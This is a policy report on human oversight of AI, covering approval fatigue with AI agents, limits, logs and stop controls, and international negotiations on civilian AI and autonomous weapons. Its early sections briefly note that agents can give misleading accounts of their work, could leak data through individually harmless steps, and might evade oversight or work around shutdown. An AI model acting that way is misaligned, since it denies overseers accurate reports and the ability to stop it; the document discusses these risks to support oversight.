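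In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user.) With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or, in Baum and Laux's terms, from being a gate to being a switch.

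The data do not show whether the interruptions came in time or how many mistakes got through. Experienced users may also have chosen different tasks. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent won't ask one if it fails to detect that it has misunderstood its instructions.

In an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers described the shortcuts they took when checking an agent's work. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They felt distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. The shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time, but an agent may not follow its plan, and tests catch only the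 problems that somebody thought to test for. The interviews don't measure how often these habits let a mistake through.

Approving each step becomes less effective as tasks get longer, even if the user stays alert. Suppose one action in 200 would do damage and the user catches 80% of those. The chance that at least one harmful action gets through is about 1% for a task of 10 actions and 39% for a task of 500. If the user gets tired and catches only half, the chance for the longer task rises to 71%. At 20 seconds each, 500 approvals would also take nearly three hours, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

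Some harm isn't visible in any single step. An agent might copy a list of customers into a working folder and, an hour later, upload the folder to a public website. A user who saw only one request at a time could reasonably approve both.

### Limits, alerts, logs and the power to stop

One alternative is to set limits before the agent starts. For example, a programmer can give it a copy of the project, with no access to the live database or the company's bank account. The programmer decides this once, before there are hundreds of requests to read, and the limits then apply to every action. But someone has to predict what could go wrong, and users will be tempted to remove limits that are too tight for the work.

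Within those limits, the software can ask for approval only when an action is unusual or hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending a message to a customer. A user who gets five requests instead of 500 has time to read them, and a larger share of them should be refused. MASAI's software sorted mammograms on a similar principle. Someone still has to write the rule for what counts as unusual, and the user won't be asked about any dangerous action that the rule misses.

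A log lets people examine the agent's work afterwards. The log should come from the system the agent runs on, because agents can give misleading accounts of what they did and why, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. People can also use records of many tasks to find and fix recurring problems, which Gaube and colleagues call "systemic oversight" and distinguish from correcting a single output as it appears. In the customer list example, people could notice that agents often leave private data in shared folders, and then block uploads from those folders.

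Reading logs is tedious, and people may not keep doing it well. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The university used the comments to update the assistant only once during the study, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked being able to share examples with one another, but they could not tell from either feature whether their comments mattered.

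The study covered only eight tutors and didn't count the errors they missed, so it can't show that boredom made their oversight worse. It does suggest telling reviewers what resulted from their corrections, a practical step that few rules on human oversight mention.

The person in charge also needs to be able to stop the agent, and the agent must not work around the order. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to the education technology magazine THE Journal, the code requires them to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows how reliably its models would follow it.

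A stop button is useful only if alerts help someone notice the problem in time. Stopping can also cause damage. If a user halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. The user then needs a backup made before the agent started.

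## What governments have agreed in declarations and principles

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that people should not, as a rule, hand over life and death decisions to AI systems. Russia and India were among them, but in 2023 both voted against the UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons. This shows how little a government gives up by endorsing a principle, though the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. The recommendation isn't binding, and India's main objection to the resolution was that the weapons convention was the proper forum.

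### Counting human control in AI principles

People who say that the world already agrees on AI ethics usually cite one of two content analyses. The earlier is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines by searching the web and following references between documents. One researcher applied 3,457 tags to relevant passages by hand. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethical principles into 11 principles, drawing on academic ethics literature. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, and no principle appeared in all of them.

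Human control is not one of the 11 headings. The closest is "freedom and autonomy", which appeared in 34 documents but also covers consent, free expression and freedom from surveillance. Passages about human checks could fall under other headings. For example, Jobin and colleagues put the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", and the view that only humans can be ultimately responsible under "responsibility".

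For the later analysis, the Berkman Klein Center's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues looked for recurring ideas in 36 prominent documents, chosen to represent a range of authors and regions. They found 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes, as *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) recounts. "Human control of technology" was one of the two least common themes, appearing in 69% of the documents, while fairness appeared in all of them.

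A third comparison, by Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, put oversight in the same category as auditing.

| Analysis | Documents | Nearest category to human control | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) |
| Hagendorff | Just over 20 | Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 (more than half) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Human control of technology | 25 (69%) |

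The figures vary because the three teams read different documents and defined their categories differently. The 69% figure for agreement on human control therefore partly reflects a decision about how to sort passages.

Human control ranks no higher in newer surveys. A 2022 survey of 70 guidelines found that transparency, privacy and accountability dominated. Another, from 2023, sorted 200 guidelines into 17 principles, none of which was human control as such. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted mentions of ethical principles in the EU's ethics guidelines and its AI Act. Human oversight or control accounted for 64 of them, or 11.4%, about half as many as transparency. But the number of mentions is a poor measure of legal force, because Article 14 of the Act creates a duty of human oversight regardless of how often the rest of the Act mentions it.

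These surveys also cover some countries better than others. In the 2019 collection, more than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an African or South American country. The researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. The agreement the researchers found was therefore largely among organisations in rich countries, and many of those organisations were not governments.

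### Three texts on human oversight

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Data protection offices tended to propose audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some documents named developers as responsible, and others named designers, institutions or industry as a whole.

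The meaning of "human oversight" varies just as much across three of the most widely endorsed texts on AI. The OECD's principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019, originally asked those who build and run AI systems to include safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". A 2024 revision changed this to human agency and oversight, and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is mostly oversight as a switch, in Baum and Laux's sense. Countries that adopt the principles make a political commitment, with no legal penalty for ignoring it.

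Oversight in UNESCO's recommendation has more to do with responsibility. Governments should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, and oversight includes scrutiny by the public as well as by individuals. Only humans may decide to hand over control to an AI system, and only in limited contexts. UNESCO's members must report on what they have done about its recommendations but do not have to follow them. The United States was not a member in 2021.

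The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution was proposed by the United States, had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. It encourages human oversight of decisions that affect users, for example by reviewing automated decisions, offering a human alternative and giving redress to people harmed by them. A complaints office could therefore count as human oversight, even if nobody reviewed decisions before they took effect. The resolution is not legally binding.

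Australia's Robodebt scheme might have satisfied most of these passages on human oversight. A government department was answerable for it, officials could have switched it off at any time, and people could challenge their debts in a tribunal. But the passages would not have required anyone to check the scheme's averaging formula. The scheme would have conflicted with other parts of the same texts, such as those on fairness and the rule of law.

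In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), the campaign group Human Rights Watch used the Fjeld survey to argue that AI principles offer precedents for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also observed that virtually all states accept that humans must have some role in the use of force, though they describe that role in different terms. The terms matter, as the dispute between supporters of "human judgment" and "meaningful human control" shows. A bank or software company's promise of human review for its own decisions also doesn't imply a position on weapons.

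### AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Since 2023 governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each of which ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the governments attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
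| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None of the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It included "appropriate human oversight" in a long list of issues that governments needed to address. In Seoul, ministers were more specific, listing a system's ability to evade human oversight among the possible sources of severe risk. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, and gave no detailed public reason.

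The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had nearly opposite complaints. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Paris text had moved away from catastrophic risk, the subject of Britain's own summit, towards inclusion and sustainability, so Britain's refusal doesn't show that it had become less willing to cooperate on catastrophic risk.

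India chose the themes of people, progress and planet for the New Delhi summit. Switzerland's Thomas Schneider praised them in his keynote and announced that Geneva would host the next summit in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and did not set up any governance. The United States therefore had little difficulty signing it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

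More governments signed in New Delhi than at any earlier summit. This is not necessarily progress, because a host can gain signatures by removing any wording that a government objects to.

### The UN's separation of civilian and military AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". The March 2024 resolution has the same limit. The Assembly's resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers military AI and excludes the civilian domain.

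The limit to the non-military domain grew stricter as governments negotiated. The second revised draft of the UN General Assembly resolution mentioned that domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had promised the panel and the Dialogue. The third revision, which appeared on 24 June 2025 according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), applied the limit to the resolution itself. The final version also restricts what the two bodies may do.

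The argument for keeping weapons out of the new panel's remit is that it made universal participation possible, which is a reasonable inference from how governments voted. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*, call a substantive step at a time when consensus is elusive. The UN's record shows that at the same meeting the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it was willing to object alone. When a UN committee considered the resolution on military AI in 2024, Russia and North Korea voted no. If the panel's remit had included weapons, governments with large military AI programmes would have had a strong reason to block it or stay away.

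Leaving out weapons secured less support than the consensus had suggested, and it did not keep the support of the United States, the country with the most computing power. In February 2026 the Assembly had to vote on appointing the panel's members, and the result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The argument against the separation is that it leaves out the gravest uses. The panel can assess how often a language model makes things up when it summarises a patient's records, but not when it summarises intelligence about a target. The Minab school strike is outside its remit, and so, arguably, is the bulk surveillance that Anthropic refused to do for the Pentagon. Tanner and colleagues report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening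 of the first Dialogue, although the Dialogue could not discuss them.

Defence ministries can recover some of the loss. If the panel establishes how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes in an office, a ministry can apply the findings to its own staff. But the panel may only publish assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Research on offices and hospitals also will not answer questions that arise only in war, such as how much civilian harm a commander may accept for a given military gain.

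### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of its size differ. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number of participants. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may be for registrations and others for attendance. Whichever figure is right, far more governments attended than had signed the Bletchley declaration.

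The United States attended, but it sent a senior adviser from the White House science office rather than a high-level representative. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

The organisers divided the discussion into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider implications, the AI divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights, which included human oversight. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the co-chairs had expected to treat human rights as part of every theme, but some participants wanted it to have its own. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows the sessions on opportunities and on the AI divide running at the same time, so a government with one delegate had to choose between them.

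Much of the programme was about making national approaches "interoperable". According to a UN transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization explained that this means different approaches can work together, not that there must be a single model of governance. It is another word that many governments can support, because they can endorse it without changing any of their rules.

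Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the meeting called for such a system. But the governments did not adopt a joint text. The official result was an 18-page summary that the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. It records their understanding of the discussion, and no government had to agree to it.

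The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
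- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate.

Human oversight is not among the four, although it was on the agenda. Global Network Initiative reports that civil society participants at an event straight after the Dialogue asked for red lines that AI must not cross and for a principle of controllability. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

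### Access, children and human rights

The governments' own statements are better evidence than the summary, because each government or group chose its own words. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while the Group of 77 and China left them out. This difference does not fit neatly into a division between rich and poor countries, or between democracies and autocracies, because EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's statement either, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77.

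Leaving human rights out of a short speech is also different from opposing them. A statement on behalf of more than 130 countries leaves out whatever some of them dislike, and nearly all of those countries had already adopted UNESCO's recommendation, which refers to human rights throughout. The finding shows that many governments did not think human rights worth their limited speaking time, or could not agree on a sentence about them, but not that they would vote against human rights.

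EJIL: Talk! considers access to AI the theme in the statements most likely to produce real commitments, particularly if it comes with the ability to govern the AI that arrives. Agreement on access is probably broader than on anything else in these texts, because it suits both governments that want AI and governments that want to sell it. But their interests differ, and the major suppliers are competing to serve them. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" at a Washington summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues describe both initiatives. Governments that call for access in Geneva may still have to decide whose AI they mean and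 on what terms.

Protecting children may be the best example of agreement about everyday AI. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, the co-chairs singled out children in their summary, and the G7 had made similar promises three weeks earlier. The harms, such as sexual deepfakes and manipulative chatbots, are already happening, and no government wants to defend them. Welfare algorithms are harder to agree on because governments run these systems themselves, whereas other people make the deepfakes that ministers condemn. If a minister promises that officials will be able to overrule a benefit score, the state has to provide the staff and time for it, and may recover less money.

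Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that universal membership gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every government accepts. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have to try to do so. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about their priorities, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Governments could object to that text, which they could not do with the first summary.

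## What negotiations show about the conditions for agreement

Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 and have lasted longer than almost any other international negotiation about AI. Nearly every government taking part accepts that humans must keep some control over these weapons, but governments have found it much harder to turn that principle into law.

### Twelve years in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure "meaningful human control". Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support such a treaty in any forum (Future of Life Institute, *Handful of countries including the US and Russia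 hamper discussions*, 2018). Russia also got the next year's meetings cut from ten days to seven. Because the group works by consensus, one government could slow its work by limiting meeting time.

The treaty's supporters failed again at the 2021 review conference, one of the periodic meetings that decide the convention's future. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

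In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. This let governments work on the contents while they disagreed about legal force, the main dispute. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it had spent 30 days in formal meetings over the three years (an automatic transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

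Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

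Other reported counts are much larger. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a campaign's list of 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. During the November conference, the same campaign counted 98 countries that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to the legal news site Jurist. A group of 50 countries, led by Ireland, asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

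| What governments supported | Number |
|---|---|
| The First Committee's resolution | 163 |
| A binding instrument in principle | 130 |
| Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it | 98 |
| Starting negotiations | 76 |
| A strict mandate, with a draft due in 2027 | 50 |

Different people made these counts on different dates, so small gaps between them mean little. But support clearly shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The committee's vote has also not grown since 2023, when 164 countries backed its first such resolution. Voting for one of these resolutions commits a government to very little. The 2025 version, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), asked the convention's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

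Only 70 of the 76 states that want negotiations belong to the convention. Those 70 make up 55% of its 128 parties, so they would be 16 states short even if the convention decided by a two-thirds majority.

### A definition and a phrase about human control

Officially, the expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and the session ended in the early hours of the next day. The text includes a definition of an autonomous weapon, which negotiators had been unable to agree on for a decade. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

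The chair explained how to read the final version before the group adopted it, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It exempts attacks on a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation. The exemption does not apply if the system decides which objects within a general class to attack.

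The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would test this definition. Russia could argue that the operator had identified the station and everything in it as a specific group of targets, so the drone was not autonomous. Ukraine could answer that the software was looking for any object that resembled a propane tank. The chair's explanation favours Ukraine's reading, but he gave it orally, and Colombia asked that future negotiators treat it as part of the foundation for their work. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the definition, raises the question of whether states reached consensus without agreement.

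The final text's passage on human control affirms that compliance with international law requires "control and human judgment", and it lists some measures for putting this into practice. The draft from that summer went further, requiring that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, had asked governments to keep these requirements (ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). The final text omits all four, along with the draft's references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

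Governments also understood the remaining words differently when they accepted them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. On Turkey's reading, a government that already obeys the laws of war would not have to change anything.

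The ICRC called the summer draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted any treaty to include two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC explains that an ordinary bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A petrol station is not military by nature either, so this rule would have prohibited an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia even if the station had been fuelling army trucks.

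### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates continued informally to get round the veto, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on Politico and NPR. Her account and the delegates' speeches in September give the main positions.

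| Government or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate binding rules |
| ICRC | Agree binding rules within a year |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not necessarily a binding protocol |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support; two EU diplomats said it resisted binding rules |
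| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Russia | More discussion, but no new restrictions |

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that these weapons could reduce harm in war. In September, the American delegate gave a more technical reason for delay, saying that experts still had to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. France raised some of the same gaps but was willing to address them in negotiations. Unfinished technical work therefore does not by itself explain why a government opposes a treaty.

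In October, France and Germany had both joined the Irish-led call for a draft protocol by the end of 2027, so their positions in November were a retreat. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under the deal negotiators reached, experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task is an advance because the experts previously had to develop only the elements of an instrument. But the parties are no closer to agreeing on its legal force than they were in 2023.

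A year earlier, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) had doubted that the experts would agree on their text and thought that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The experts did agree, but Liu was right about the negotiations. It proved easier to agree on what an instrument might contain than to agree to be bound by it.

### What a veto does to a text

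Suppose each of the convention's 128 parties has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed text, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.98 to the power of 128, or about 7.5%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 28%. For an even chance of agreement, every government would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would pass practically every time.

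Most governments were never going to object to a treaty, and the campaigners count about a dozen opponents. Governments also do not decide independently. If 12 opponents each had an 80% chance of giving way and decided separately, all 12 would give way only 7% of the time. If 11 of them followed the twelfth, the chance of all 12 giving way would be 80%. Diplomats therefore have good reason to concentrate on the government that others follow.

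A government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet while another objects, which can make it hard to tell who stands in the way of agreement. Russia did most of the blocking in November, but two EU diplomats also named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. If Russia had changed its mind, one or more of those governments might have had to use its own veto.

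The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but negotiators rewrite it until nobody objects. The September report passed this way. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil complained that the prohibitions had become less clear. A veto therefore often produces a weaker agreement rather than none, so counting successful votes will understate its effect.

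### A binding treaty on civilian AI

Governments have written a binding treaty on civilian AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025.

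The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must provide for transparency and oversight suited to the risks, and for remedies when a system seriously affects someone's rights. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures".

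The convention does not cover national defence, so military systems such as Maven and Lavender fall outside it. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does cover systems like the Dutch fraud score, because a public authority used it. A bank's credit score might be covered in one country and left to softer measures in another.

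These exemptions and the treaty's limited membership made it easier to sign. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, and China took no part in the negotiations. Enforcement is light because governments report to a conference of the parties and the convention has no court of its own.

Even after countries sign, the convention takes effect only once five have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By autumn 2025, it had more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and seems unlikely to ratify. A government that signs but does not ratify must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet required to provide anyone a remedy.

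### Narrow promises about military AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their reasons for agreeing on this are worth examining because the two governments agree on little else about military AI.

The promise concerned a single decision, and neither leader wanted to leave it to software. Neither had to give up a weapon, define AI or admit an inspector. A mistaken launch would also be a disaster for both countries, whereas an autonomous drone may give one army an advantage.

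The statement does not cover the information that reaches the person who decides. Software could wrongly report an incoming attack and leave a president a few minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, much as a human approved the strike in Minab on the basis of old intelligence. The statement was also a political commitment by two leaders, one of whom left office two months later.

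Broader promises have lost support. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

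None of the three texts was legally binding, so fear of legal duties cannot fully explain the decline. More detail may have put some governments off. The change of US president probably mattered too, since the United States had supported the first two texts.

### Five possible conditions for agreement

The September text contained a shared definition but did not lead to a treaty in November, so a shared definition is not enough for one. A general definition is not always necessary either, because everyone knows what launching a nuclear weapon means. But for autonomous weapons, the definition largely determines what a government gives up. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. An army would want to buy few, if any, of the weapons banned under that definition.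 Governments could therefore agree on a ban quickly by defining the banned weapon narrowly enough.

The decision rule is more plausibly a condition for agreement. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional arms, is close to a direct test. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Changing the rule produced a treaty, but Russia never joined it, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

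Verification is particularly hard for AI weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can allow a drone that needed a human pilot to choose its own targets. Governments removed several requirements, including one that weapons be traceable, which could have helped investigators check after an attack whether a person had chosen the target. Turkey also insisted that the text not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Investigators can check some things without cooperation, as Ukrainian investigators did when they noticed that the wreckage had no antenna, but only after the weapon has been used.

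Still, verification does not seem to be what stopped the talks. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules before the parties had a verification scheme, and the nuclear statement did not include one. Verification probably matters more for whether a treaty lasts, because an army that gives up a useful weapon will want to know that its rival has done the same.

Poorer countries may want something in return for joining. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The equivalent in civilian AI would be computing power, data and training, which governments put first in the UN's consultation. The weapons talks offered nothing comparable, yet many developing countries supported a treaty. The Philippines told the preparatory meeting that the issue should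 not be left mainly to the great military powers. Countries that cannot afford autonomous armies have a reason to want limits on those of other countries. That could change as the weapons become cheaper, and India already reminds other delegations that states face "different security realities".

Treaty supporters and opponents argue most about whether the leading powers must take part. Singapore's delegate said many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that it would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. This argument is convincing for a rule meant to restrain those states, but less so for a rule on welfare software, which would protect a Dutch family just as well if the United States did not join.

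The history of landmines gives some support to both sides. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty helped make the weapon disreputable, and for years the United States largely kept to its terms outside the Korean peninsula. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they no longer wanted to do without a weapon that Russia was using.

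### Rival groups around Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers are meanwhile building separate groups. In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel, and India joined in early 2026.

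Neither group exists mainly to restrain the use of AI. Each offers access to technology or investment, and a country that depends on one of them for its computing power may hesitate to vote against that group's sponsor in other forums. The EU diplomats named six governments as resisting binding weapons rules alongside Russia, and five of them were founding members of Pax Silica. This does not show that the partnership influenced them, because they were American allies with advanced arms industries long before it existed, and Turkey, the sixth, took the same view without being a founding member.

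Groups like these could still make a wider agreement easier, because two blocs with common internal rules would have fewer positions to reconcile than 128 separate governments. But so far their members have agreed on supplies and cooperation, so each bloc has few common restraints to reconcile with the other's.

On 19 November, during the Geneva conference, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The American delegation in Geneva acted consistently with both remarks. It praised the agreed definition, called for more expert work and suggested that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war. It then accepted a mandate that left the question of binding rules open. The United States seems willing to agree to texts that let it decide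 for itself. The Pentagon's own directive takes roughly the same approach to human judgment.

China has been less explicit. Its delegate welcomed the September text, supported further development of rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not say whether the result should be binding. China can avoid taking a position on that as long as Russia and the United States object.

### Whether to seek a global regime at all

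For most everyday AI, a global treaty may not be worth the effort, because a government can correct its own system for scoring benefit claimants, for example, whatever its neighbours do. Countries also disagree about privacy, free speech and how much the state should know about its citizens, so any rules they all accepted would probably be weaker than those the EU already has. Separate national laws also let governments see which rules work.

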